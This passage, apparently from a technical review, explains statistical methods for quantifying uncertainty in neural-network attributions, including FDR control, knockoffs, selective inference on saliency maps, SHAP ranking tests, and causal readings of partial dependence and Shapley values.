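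They suggest that networks trained on digits may converge to similar solutions, but they also point to the choice of prior. One prior gave every weight an independent normal distribution. Networks with random weights rarely resemble a digit classifier, so the errors in explaining them may have little relevance to real digits. The other was centred on a network partly trained on separate digit images. This is more realistic, but if the random models are all similar to that network, the margin may not account for more unusual functions that could have produced the data.

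They also applied the method to average importance in eight tables of real data. Engine displacement, horsepower and car weight were clearly important for fuel economy. For a protein dataset, the intervals were too wide to rank the inputs.

### No true attribution to check against

The methods differ in what supports their intervals.

| Interval | What varies | Support for its coverage |
|---|---|---|
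| BayesLIME and BayesSHAP | Altered copies of one input | Checked against longer runs on the same model |
| Laplace band | Draws from an approximate posterior | Proved for one more draw, only assumed for the exact posterior or $f_0$ |
| Range of an ensemble | Random seed | Proved for one more network, only assumed for $f_0$ |
| Conformal interval | True model, outcomes and training | Proved on average over the prior |

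Real data can't show whether an interval covers the attribution of $f_0$, because attributions are never observed. We can check an interval for a prediction by counting how often it contains the outcome in new or held-out cases. A patient's record includes the blood pressure and whether the complication occurred, but not how much the blood pressure contributed to the risk. An attribution computed from another trained network would only be another estimate.

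Some datasets allow a partial check of an explanation. In the voltage study, the researchers knew exactly when each simulated disturbance began and ended, and measured what share of the total score fell in that period. The share was 67.1% for the original network and 69.1% for the 5th percentile of the Laplace draws. The corresponding figures for dropout and a five-member ensemble were 65.4% and 64.2%. But the location of a disturbance does not give the true occlusion score. During a power interruption, the voltage is already close to zero, so replacing that part of the signal with zeros hardly changes the input, and the correct occlusion score can be small.

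In a simulation, the researcher chooses the function and so knows the correct explanation. Slack and colleagues used a function with a different linear formula in each of four regions and found that explanations with narrower BayesLIME intervals were closer to the true coefficients. This supports treating a wide interval as a warning, but it doesn't test coverage.

To test coverage for a particular application, an analyst can keep the real inputs and generate outcomes from a known function that resembles the fitted network. The analyst then retrains the network and recomputes the explanation and its interval on each simulated dataset. With 200 datasets, an estimated coverage of 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. There is little reason to trust an interval on the real data if it fails this test, but passing shows only that it works for functions like the simulated one,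 which may be unusually easy for the same kind of network to learn. The test also requires at least 200 training runs, and many more for conformal intervals. If retraining the network takes too much computation, analysts can directly check only intervals that hold the trained network fixed.

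## Many inputs at once, and hypotheses suggested by the explanation

The tests in the previous sections control the error rate for one hypothesis that the analyst chose before seeing the data. An analyst who tests 100 independent irrelevant inputs at the 5% level will find five of them significant on average, and the chance of at least one false finding is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. Testing only the input or image region that stands out in an explanation doesn't avoid the problem, because the analyst has already used the explanation to select it from all the candidates.

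### The false discovery rate

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 inputs, a p-value then has to be below 0.0005, which keeps the chance of even one false finding at 5% or less but misses many weak effects. Someone who screens thousands of genes can usually live with a few false leads, as long as most of the leads are real. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings among all findings,

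$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{\text{number of false findings}}{\text{number of findings}}\right]$$

where the ratio counts as zero if there are no findings.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the FDR below a chosen level $q$. It sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $qk/m$, and selects the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Here is an example with ten inputs and $q = 10\%$.

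| Rank | p-value | Limit | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.05 | No |
| 6 to 10 | 0.21 to 0.94 | 0.06 to 0.10 | No |

The third p-value exceeds its limit, but the procedure selects the third input anyway because the fourth p-value is within its limit. Bonferroni at the same 10% level would select only the first two inputs. The limits make sense if we count false findings. With a cutoff of 0.038, ten irrelevant inputs would produce 0.38 false findings on average, which is 9.5% of the four selected.

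The guarantee holds for independent p-values and for some kinds of positive dependence. The FDR is also an average over datasets, so it can meet the target even if most of the selected inputs are irrelevant in some datasets. Wen, Ren and Zou (2026), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, applied the procedure to leave-one-out importance in simulated data with 250 inputs, 25 of them relevant. At a target of 20%, the FDR was 14.6% and the power, the average share of relevant inputs found, was 16.2%. Wen and colleagues report that the procedure selected either no inputs or far too many. Selecting all 250 inputs in 16.2% of the datasets and none in the others would give the same FDR and power.

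The p-values of irrelevant inputs are correlated because of the sample splitting that avoids the degenerate null. For an irrelevant input, the models fitted with and without it are nearly identical, so its estimated importance is mostly the difference in average loss between the two halves of the test data. That difference is the same for every irrelevant input.

### Knockoffs

A knockoff is an artificial copy of an input that serves as its control. The analyst generates the knockoffs from the inputs, without using the outcome, so that swapping any inputs with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of inputs and knockoffs unchanged. A knockoff therefore keeps its input's correlations with the other inputs, whereas shuffling a column in Mandel and Barnett's permutation test destroyed them.

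The analyst then trains one model on the inputs and the knockoffs together and computes

$$W_j = |Z_j| - |\tilde Z_j|$$

where $Z_j$ is the importance score of input $j$ and $\tilde Z_j$ is that of its knockoff. If the input is irrelevant, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates the number of false findings among the large positive ones. The procedure selects every input with $W_j \ge t$, for the smallest $t$ at which

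$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

If ten inputs are above 0.5 and one is below $-0.5$, the ratio at $t = 0.5$ is $2/10$, which just meets a target of 20%. Because of the 1 added to the numerator, the procedure at this target selects either at least five inputs or none.

Knockoffs don't require p-values, and the importance score only has to treat an input and its knockoff alike. A network that fits badly will find fewer relevant inputs, but this doesn't raise the FDR above its target.

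However, knockoffs don't help with copied inputs. If two normal inputs with variance 1 have a correlation of 0.9, and both knockoffs resemble their originals equally closely, the correlation between each input and its knockoff must be at least 0.8, which makes it hard to tell an input from its knockoff. If one input is an exact copy of the other, each knockoff is identical to its input and $W_j$ is always zero.

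### DeepPINK

In *DeepPINK*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018) first fed inputs and knockoffs into an ordinary network, which often detected very little. They then added a layer that pairs each input only with its own knockoff. Unit $j$ computes $z_jx_j + \tilde z_j \tilde x_j$, and the two weights start equal, so the input and its knockoff compete during training. Each importance score is one of these weights multiplied by the weights on the paths from unit $j$ to the output, and $W_j$ is the difference between the squared scores.

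The simulated data had 1,000 observations of correlated normal inputs. In the linear setting, 30 inputs affected the outcome. In the nonlinear setting, the outcome was half the cube of a weighted sum of ten inputs, plus noise. The target FDR was 20%. Each table cell gives the FDR, then the power.

| Inputs | Linear, DeepPINK | Linear, ordinary network | Cubic, DeepPINK | Cubic, ordinary network |
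|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5%, 100% | 15%, 100% | 13%, 98% | 17%, 89% |
| 400 | 2%, 97% | 29%, 95% | 2%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| 1,000 | 2%, 97% | 1%, 40% | 7%, 100% | 4%, 16% |
| 3,000 | 5%, 97% | 11%, 43% | 5%, 100% | 5%, 31% |

There were only 20 datasets per setting, so the 29% may be chance. The gain in power is too large for that.

Lu and colleagues also looked for mutations that make HIV resistant to drugs. For one drug, DeepPINK selected 18 mutations, all of which were on an existing list of mutations associated with treatment by that class of drugs. Controlling the FDR doesn't guarantee that a second run will select the same inputs. *GRIP2* (2026), a later deep knockoff method, also measures how much the selected sets overlap when the noise and the starting weights change.

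### When the input distribution is wrong

Knockoffs avoid the impossibility result of Shah and Peters by assuming that the analyst knows the distribution of the inputs. Lu and colleagues assume that the inputs are normally distributed and estimate their correlations from the data. The HIV inputs record only whether a mutation is present, so they can't be normally distributed, and the guarantee is at best approximate for them.

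The same doubt applies to *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025), a study of a small language model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 such features and used knockoffs to find those related to the sentiment of 4,096 sentences from film reviews. At a target FDR of 10%, the method selected 129. The knockoffs came from a normal distribution, which almost never produces an exact zero, but one of the top features was zero for all but 5.2% of the inputs. Enkhbayar did not test the method on data with known relevant features, so we don't know how far the real FDR is from 10%. Enkhbayar also treats the other 75% of the features as noise or spurious correlation, but the method may have missed some relevant ones.

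Wen and colleagues avoid modelling the input distribution. They train one model for the outcome, replace input $j$ by a constant in the test cases, and measure how much the loss rises. They compute the two losses on separate halves of the test data, with a new random split for every input. This removes the dependence that made the leave-one-out p-values unreliable. For irrelevant inputs, the estimated increases are roughly symmetric around zero, so the number of large negative values can again be used to estimate the number of false findings. To gain power, they multiply each estimate by the loss after the replacement.

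For standardised inputs they recommend a constant of 1.645. In a linear model, a constant $c$ gives an input with coefficient $b_j$ an importance of $(1+c^2)b_j^2$, so a larger constant makes relevant inputs easier to find. It also moves the test cases further from the training data, which magnifies the model's errors.

They compared this method with knockoffs that assume normal inputs, using 600 observations, 100 inputs (20 of them relevant) and a nonlinear outcome. The target FDR was again 20%. Each cell gives the FDR and then the power over 400 datasets.

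| Dependence between inputs | Normal, knockoffs | Normal, new method | Heavy-tailed, knockoffs | Heavy-tailed, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8%, 80.3% | 18.3%, 81.0% | 8.2%, 80.4% | 18.5%, 79.3% |
| 0.2 | 8.6%, 80.4% | 17.6%, 81.1% | 14.0%, 81.5% | 18.7%, 79.5% |
| 0.4 | 10.9%, 78.8% | 18.6%, 81.1% | 23.4%, 82.0% | 17.5%, 79.3% |
| 0.6 | 13.1%, 67.9% | 19.8%, 81.3% | 29.5%, 76.8% | 20.4%, 77.6% |

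With heavy-tailed, dependent inputs, the knockoffs have the wrong distribution and almost 30% of their findings are false. The new method keeps the share of false findings close to the target, but its power depends on how well the model predicts. The table gives its results with an ensemble of several learners. With boosted trees alone, its power in the last row falls to 46.4% for heavy-tailed inputs.

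Knockoffs can also be the better choice. In a linear simulation with 300 normal inputs, a fifth of them relevant, and 1,000 observations, knockoffs found 96.4% of the relevant inputs and the new method found 59.3%. When only a twentieth were relevant and there were 400 observations, the new method found 94.0% and knockoffs found 26.9%. None of these experiments used a neural network. The theory also requires the fitted model to approach the best possible one.

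### Testing a region that the network chose

A saliency map is an attribution for images, with one score per pixel. Suppose the map for a network trained on brain scans highlights a region, and a doctor wants to know whether that region differs from healthy tissue. Comparing its average brightness with that of the same region in a healthy person's scan can make noise look like a real difference. This is because the map was computed from the same scan, and it tends to highlight places where the noise happens to look like a tumour.

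If an image is pure noise with 100 independent pixels and we test only the brightest one, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis in 99.4% of such images. This matches the figure at the start of the section because picking the maximum amounts to running all 100 tests.

Selective inference corrects the p-value by asking how unusual the result is among only those images in which the network would have chosen the same region. Suppose that the difference in brightness has a standard error of 0.20 and that the observed difference is 0.46, or 2.3 standard errors. The ordinary two-sided p-value is 0.02. Suppose also that the network highlights exactly this region only when the difference is above 0.40. Then the right comparison is with other differences above 0.40, and

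$$p = \frac{P(Z \ge 2.3)}{P(Z \ge 2)} = \frac{0.0107}{0.0228} = 0.47$$

where $Z$ is standard normal. A difference of 0.46 is quite ordinary for a region that needed 0.40 to get noticed. A difference of 0.80 would give a p-value of 0.001.

### Tracing the choice along a line

For a real network, nobody knows in advance which differences lead to the same region. *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Neural Network-based Image Segmentation by Selective Inference* (Duy, Iwazaki and Takeuchi, 2020) showed how to find these differences for networks whose output divides the image into regions. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) extended the method to saliency maps. It defines the region as all pixels with a saliency score above a threshold $\tau$, and assumes that each scan is a fixed signal plus independent normal noise with a known variance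 $\sigma^2$.

1. Hold the chosen region fixed. With $m$ pixels in it, the difference in average brightness is now a fixed weighted sum of pixels. If the true averages are equal, it has mean zero and variance $2\sigma^2/m$ before we account for the choice.
2. Hold everything else about the two scans fixed as well. Only the difference $z$ can still vary, so the possible pairs of scans lie on a line. Raising $z$ by one brightens the region by one half in the patient's scan and darkens it by one half in the healthy scan.
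3. Follow the patient's scan along this line. A network made of ReLUs, convolutions and max-pooling is piecewise linear, so within each interval of $z$ the saliency of a pixel has the form $\kappa z + \rho$. It crosses the threshold at $z = (\tau - \rho)/\kappa$. Going through the intervals one after the other gives the set $\mathcal{Z}$ of all values at which the network chooses the same region.
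4. Compute the p-value from the normal distribution truncated to $\mathcal{Z}$, as in the example.

If the noise assumption is true, the test wrongly rejects in exactly 5% of the cases in which the network chooses this region. The result holds for a single scan and doesn't require the network to be accurate.

Miwa and colleagues checked this on 1,000 pairs of pure-noise images at each of four sizes, from 64 to 4,096 pixels. The selective test kept its error rate at the nominal 5%, but the ordinary test did not. A Bonferroni correction also controlled the error rate, but it has to account for every possible region, and an image with 256 pixels has $2^{256}$ of them, about $10^{77}$. In tests with real signals of four strengths, the Bonferroni correction had the lowest power and the selective test had the highest.

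They also give results for a few brain scans. In two scans without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 in both, and the selective p-values were 0.43 and 0.78. In a scan with a tumour, the selective p-value was 0.0002. These examples are illustrations and don't measure how often the test is right about patients.

The noise assumption is strong for real scans, where neighbouring pixels often share noise. If shared noise doubled the true standard error in the example to 0.40, the calculation would still use 0.20, and the observed difference would appear to be twice as many standard errors from zero as it really is. The hypothesis also concerns only the region's brightness, so rejecting it doesn't show that the network relied on the region for its prediction. Two healthy brains will rarely have exactly the same average brightness in a region, so a precise enough test could reject the hypothesis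 even when neither brain has a tumour.

### Attention maps and other extensions

A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and its attention weights determine how much each patch draws on the others. These weights aren't piecewise linear, so the points where a pixel crosses the threshold can't be solved for exactly. *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) instead evaluates the map at many points along the line, with smaller steps where a pixel is near the threshold. The error in the p-value shrinks as the smallest step gets smaller.

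Their test allows correlated noise, as long as the analyst knows the covariance or can estimate it from other data. In a scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.000 and the selective one was 0.801. The test needs no healthy scan because it compares the inside of the region with the rest of the same image. This comparison has a weakness, since healthy tissue and an empty background also differ in brightness. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) applies selective inference to networks that take graphs as input, and conditions on the chosen subgraph.

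### Is the top-five list right?

Many explanations report only the five highest scores. Intervals for the individual scores don't show whether these are the right five inputs or in the right order. The top input ranks first partly because its estimate happened to be high.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test rankings with selective inference. They assume that the estimated scores are independent, normal and unbiased, with known variances. Usually the runner-up is the hardest competitor to rule out, and the test then confirms first place if

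$$\frac{\hat\phi_1 - \hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}} > 1.96$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard errors of the two scores. A one-sided test between two inputs named in advance would need only 1.645. The stricter cutoff accounts for the choice of the winner, since one of two equally important inputs always comes out ahead. Remarkably, the number of other inputs doesn't matter. A Bonferroni correction for all 190 pairs among 20 inputs would need a ratio of about 3.5.

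To confirm an ordering, the procedure tests the top-ranked input against every input below it, then does the same for the second, and so on until a test fails. Suppose the scores are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.23, each with a standard error of 0.02. The gap between the first two scores is 2.1 times the gap's own standard error, but the next gap is only 0.35 times its standard error, so the procedure confirms only first place. A separate test ignores the order and checks whether a list of preset length contains the right inputs.

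Goldwasser and Hooker tried both tests on SHAP values for neural networks trained on five datasets, with 30 predictions per dataset and 50 runs for each prediction. At the 5% level, no prediction had an error rate above 4%, even though one of the two SHAP algorithms produces correlated scores. On a dataset of German credit applicants, the test failed to confirm even the first rank for more than a quarter of the predictions, and the median number of confirmed ranks was one.

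More sampling can separate close scores, but an analyst who keeps sampling until the test succeeds will make too many errors. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two remedies: a stricter test that remains valid however often the analyst checks, and a resampling method that discards the samples for an undecided pair and draws a new batch. The new batch is large enough to separate the two scores if the first estimate of the gap was right. If single samples have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the scores differ by 0.01, the batch needs about 6,900 samples for each input. At the 10% level, the resampling method's error rate reached but never exceeded 10%. The stricter test often ran out of samples before it could confirm the order of five inputs.

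For a single prediction, these tests account only for the random sampling in SHAP or LIME. Retraining the network with a different seed may therefore produce a different ranking of the inputs that also passes the same test.

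## When an attribution can be read as a causal effect

Suppose the hospital's network predicts a high risk of complications for a patient, and blood pressure has a large positive SHAP value. A doctor may conclude that lowering the patient's blood pressure would lower the risk. To reach this conclusion, the doctor must first infer from the SHAP value that the network would predict a lower risk if we entered a lower blood pressure. The doctor must then infer from the lower prediction that a treatment that lowers the patient's real blood pressure would prevent complications. Each inference needs its own assumptions, and a confidence interval around the SHAP value does not justify either one.

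### From the score to the network's response

An input's SHAP value can be negative even when increasing that input would raise the model's output. For example, the one-input model $f(x) = x^2 - x$ has a slope of 1 at $x = 1$, so a small increase in $x$ raises the output. If $x$ is $-1$, 0 or 1 in the data with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, the average output is 0.6. With only one input, the SHAP value is the output minus the average output. The output at $x = 1$ is 0, so the SHAP value there is $-0.6$.

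*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such failures affect every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-input functions, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the input being explained, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs.

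The theorem concerns a user who wants to distinguish two kinds of behaviour near a case, for instance whether the output rises or falls with the input. It has two premises:

- Part of the baseline distribution lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The model class is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the neighbourhood with a piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size usually are.

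Then any decision rule based only on the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the probability that the rule answers correctly for the least favourable model with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is that probability for the least favourable model with the second behaviour. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so the rule is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

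The proof works because the two properties make the score of a one-input function equal to $f(x)$ minus the function's average. Whatever shape the function has near $x$, we can change it elsewhere to give the average, and therefore the score, any value we like. For an input spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, the functions $x$, $-x$ and 0 all have a SHAP value of zero at $x = 0$, although the first rises, the second falls and the third is flat.

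This is a worst-case result that may not describe a particular network, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study an average over simple functions, $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline has mean zero and the average of $x^n$ is between 0.5 and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of these functions. That share depends heavily on the baseline. With $n = 2$ and a baseline fixed at 0.8, much closer to the input, it is only about 2%.

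They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output responded. They then used the attribution scores to predict the direction of the response and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because both predictions were about small changes. On the images, no method did much better than guessing.

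### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can compute a SHAP value can also run the model on a changed input and see how the output changes. For a very small change to the input, the gradient gives this effect. For a larger one, a few runs are enough if we know how steeply the output can change.

Suppose the slope of the model's output with respect to an input never exceeds 1 in absolute value, and we want to know whether the output changes by 0.01 or more anywhere while the input rises by 0.05. We evaluate the model after increases of about 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05. If all three outputs equal the original one, the output can't have moved by more than about 0.008 between these points, so it stays within 0.01 of its original value over the whole range.

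The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. For ten inputs with the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 random queries would detect a change with more than 90% probability and no false positives. Running that many queries is practical for many networks. Finding the maximum slope of a large network is harder, and without it the queries could miss a sharp spike.

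### What a single explanation rules out

The need for such a limit is also the main result of Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with a set of functions that the model could be, such as all decision trees of depth three. Knowing the model's prediction for one case leaves the functions that make the same prediction. Knowing the explanation as well leaves those that also have the same explanation. They call an explanation informative if

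$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

where $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ are the two remaining sets. $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can match random labels of $+1$ and $-1$ at $n$ random points.

A gradient is informative about the effect of changing an input if both the gradient and its rate of change are limited. For example, suppose the slope at the case is 2 and can't change by more than 10 per unit of input. Raising the input by 0.1 then raises the output by 0.2, give or take 0.05. If the model could be any differentiable function, it could turn sharply right next to the case, so the slope of 2 would give no definite information about an increase of 0.1 or any other size.

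Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth, even though SHAP uses the function's outputs at inputs far from the case being explained. For trees of limited depth, SHAP values are informative if $n$ is large enough.

An explanation can fail this test and still be useful. If a model is a sum of one-input functions, an input's marginal SHAP value is exactly its contribution minus its average contribution. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP isn't informative even for such sums when the one-input functions are trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP value still measures the input's contribution correctly, but the functions consistent with it can fit random labels as well as before. An informative explanation may also reduce the complexity of the set of possible functions by only a negligible amount.

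They suggest that developers add a guarantee to an explanation, such as a radius within which the gradient changes only slowly. They also doubt that current local explanations would satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns the right to an explanation of certain decisions.

### Partial dependence and back-door adjustment

Direct queries complete the first step, since they show how the network responds. For the second step, we need to know when that response equals a causal effect. The partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, sets input $j$ to a value $x$ for every case, leaves the other inputs as they are, and averages the model's outputs:

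$$\text{PD}_j(x) = \int \hat f(x, x_{-j})\, p(x_{-j})\, \mathrm{d}x_{-j}$$

Causal inference has a formula for the mean outcome if someone set $X_j$ to $x$ for everybody, written with the operator "do":

$$E[Y \mid do(X_j = x)] = \int E[Y \mid X_j = x, X_{-j} = x_{-j}]\, p(x_{-j})\, \mathrm{d}x_{-j}$$

This is back-door adjustment, with all the other inputs as control variables. Zhao and Hastie (2021), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, start from the observation that the two formulas are the same, except that one contains the fitted model and the other the true conditional mean. The plot therefore shows the causal effect under these conditions:

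- The model is close to the conditional mean, including at the combinations of inputs that the average creates.
- The other inputs block all confounding between $X_j$ and the outcome.
- None of the other inputs is an effect of $X_j$.
- There is overlap, so the data contain the combinations in the average.

The second and third conditions form the back-door criterion, which *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* states in terms of a causal graph. The other inputs must block every path between $X_j$ and the outcome that begins with an arrow into $X_j$, and must not include descendants of $X_j$. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) notes that observational data alone can neither verify nor refute this criterion.

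The conditions can hold for one input of a network and fail for another. In the earlier example with $Y = 2X + 3Z$, $Z$ influences $X$. If the network takes both as inputs, the partial dependence plot for $X$ has a slope of 2, which is the causal effect of $X$ on $Y$. The plot for $Z$ has a slope of 3, but the total effect of $Z$ is $3 + 2 \times 0.4 = 3.8$, because with the standard deviations used there, raising $Z$ by one unit also raises $X$ by 0.4.

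### When a cause looks irrelevant

An attribution can miss a causal effect entirely. Suppose a doctor randomises the dose $T$ of a drug, the drug changes blood pressure by $M = 2T + \text{noise}$, and the outcome is $Y = 3M$. One more unit of the drug then raises the outcome by 6. A network trained on both $T$ and $M$ learns $3M$, so the dose has a flat partial dependence plot, zero gradient and zero marginal SHAP value. If we train on the dose alone, its slope becomes 6, but the predictions get worse because the dose carries no information about the noise in $M$. Choosing the more accurate network would therefore mean choosing the one whose attributions miss the effect.

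*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects on the model's output, which are the effects of changing one input while the others keep their original values. To show the total effect, it proposes a plot made by updating the other inputs with a causal model before evaluating the network. In the example, that plot has a slope of 6.

A direct effect on the network's output need not be a direct effect on the patient, either. Suppose a hidden variable $U$ also affects both blood pressure and the outcome, so that

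$$M = 2T + U + e, \qquad Y = 3M + 2U$$

where $U$ and $e$ are independent and standard normal. Given the dose and the blood pressure, the best guess for $U$ is half of $M - 2T$, so an accurate network learns $4M - 2T$. Its partial dependence plot for the dose slopes down by 2 per unit. The drug's direct effect on the outcome is zero and its total effect is still 6. Here $M$ is a harmful control, since it is a common effect of the dose and $U$.

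### Changing an entry and changing a patient

Marginal SHAP nevertheless has a sound causal interpretation, which Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) set out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers that someone enters into the algorithm. Normally the two are equal, but we can change an entry without changing the person. In the system that consists of the entries and the output, the entries are the only causes of the output and don't affect each other. If we set the entries in a set $S$ and leave the others alone, the mean output is

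$$E[\hat Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[\hat f(x_S, X_{-S})]$$

where $\hat Y$ is the output. The right side is what marginal SHAP computes for the visible inputs in $S$, and for a single input it is the partial dependence plot. It doesn't require a causal graph of the world or an assumption about confounding.

Janzing and colleagues reject conditional SHAP as a measure of this kind of intervention because it can give a nonzero score to an entry that the model ignores, as in an earlier example.

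Janzing and colleagues intervene on the input entries and say they are not describing causal relations outside the computer. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) objects that marginal SHAP ignores the possibility that changing one feature in the real world changes another. In the drug example, giving a different dose changes blood pressure, but entering a different dose leaves the recorded blood pressure unchanged. The two papers are compatible because an auditor needs to know the effect of changing the entry, while a doctor choosing a dose needs to know the effect of giving it.

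Even the auditor's question is harder to answer when the explanation refers to features that aren't entries in the network's input. An auditor can change a pixel in an X-ray directly, but "chest tube present" isn't an input entry, and other properties of the image may affect both that feature and the output. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) therefore applies a causal discovery algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. The algorithm sorts such high-level features into causes, possible causes and non-causes of the output.

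### Shapley values with causal knowledge

Causal Shapley values consider interventions on the real-world variables behind the inputs, rather than on the input entries themselves. The method draws the hidden inputs from the distribution they would have if someone had set the visible ones to their values. Asymmetric Shapley values use the ordinary conditional distribution, but average only over input orderings in which causes appear before their effects.

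To compare them, suppose the dose $T$ and the noise in $M = 2T + \text{noise}$ are standard normal, and a patient has a dose of 1 and a blood pressure $M$ of 3, both measured from the average. One model computes $3M$ and outputs 9 for this patient. Another ignores blood pressure, computes $6T$ and outputs 6. The average output of both models is zero.

| Method | Model $3M$: dose | Model $3M$: blood pressure | Model $6T$: dose | Model $6T$: blood pressure |
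|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | 3 | 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Causal Shapley values | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Causal and conditional values agree for the model $3M$ because blood pressure has the same distribution whether the dose is set or observed. They differ for the model $6T$ because conditional SHAP gives blood pressure credit as evidence of the dose, even though raising someone's blood pressure doesn't change the dose they took.

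Compared with an average dose, this patient's dose raised the expected outcome by 6. For the model $3M$, only the asymmetric value equals this total effect. The causal Shapley value is 3 because in half of the orders the blood pressure is fixed first, and the dose can then no longer change the output. A causal Shapley value therefore need not equal the effect of a treatment. The method can also split a score into direct and indirect parts, and here the dose's 3 points are entirely indirect.

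Suppose instead that a hidden common cause, rather than the drug, produced the correlation between $T$ and $M$. Setting $T$ would then not change $M$, and the causal Shapley values for the model $3M$ would become 0 and 9. Asymmetric values with $T$ first would still be 6 and 3, because the conditional distribution is the same in both cases. *Causal Shapley Values* describes its method as the more direct and robust way to use causal knowledge. The method uses a causal chain graph, which orders groups of inputs without requiring every arrow within a group.

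Both methods depend on causal knowledge that the network can't supply, and both still explain the model's output, including its errors.

### Importance in a randomised experiment

An experiment can take the place of the causal graph. If researchers randomise every input independently, there are no confounders and no input affects another. Zhang and Gao (2026), in *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability*, develop confidence intervals for this setting. They define the total explainability of an input, or of a set of inputs $S$, as

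$$\xi_S = \frac{\text{Var}\bigl(Y(W) - Y(W'_S, W_{-S})\bigr)}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $W$ is the list of randomised inputs, $Y(W)$ is a person's potential outcome under them, and $W'_S$ is a fresh random draw for the inputs in $S$. The measure is how much a person's outcome would change if we drew the inputs in $S$ again.

No one observes both outcomes, so the experiment alone doesn't identify $\xi_S$. Suppose half the people have an outcome of 1 and half an outcome of 0, whether they get a treatment or not. The treatment may do nothing, in which case $\xi$ is 0. It may also reverse everybody's outcome, and with an even chance of treatment $\xi$ is then 1. The data look the same in both cases. Zhang and Gao exclude the second by assuming that the outcome is a function of the inputs plus an error that stays the same for each person whatever inputs they get. With independent inputs, this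 gives

$$\xi_S = \frac{E\bigl[E[Y \mid W]^2\bigr] - E\bigl[E[Y \mid W_{-S}]^2\bigr]}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

This is the leave-one-out importance from earlier, measured by $R^2$. It has a causal meaning here because of the experimental design and the assumption about the error.

In the previous example with $f_0(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2$ and noise of variance 2, the total explainability is 0.5 for the first input and 0.25 for the second, compared with Shapley shares of 0.375 and 0.125. The interaction accounts for 0.25 of the variance. Total explainability includes all of it for each input, while the Shapley shares split it equally between them. Zhang and Gao also define a separate measure for the interaction, which is 0.25 here.

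### Its interval and randomization test

The interval uses cross-fitting and a plug-in estimate corrected with the influence function. Zhang and Gao derive two versions. The first uses the independence of the inputs and is at least as precise as the second in large samples, but it requires estimating more nuisance functions. In simulations with three inputs, both versions had accurate coverage when the nuisance functions were known. When these functions were estimated, the first version could be unstable and its coverage too low, so Zhang and Gao recommend the second unless the analyst trusts the nuisance estimates. The simulations used flexible learners other than deep networks.

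If $\xi_S$ is zero, the null is degenerate and the interval is unreliable. A value of zero also means that changing the inputs in $S$ would not change anyone's outcome, so we can test for it by shuffling these inputs among the people and recomputing the estimate many times, much as in Mandel and Barnett's test. Here the inputs are independent by design, so shuffling destroys no correlations and the test has the correct error rate at any sample size.

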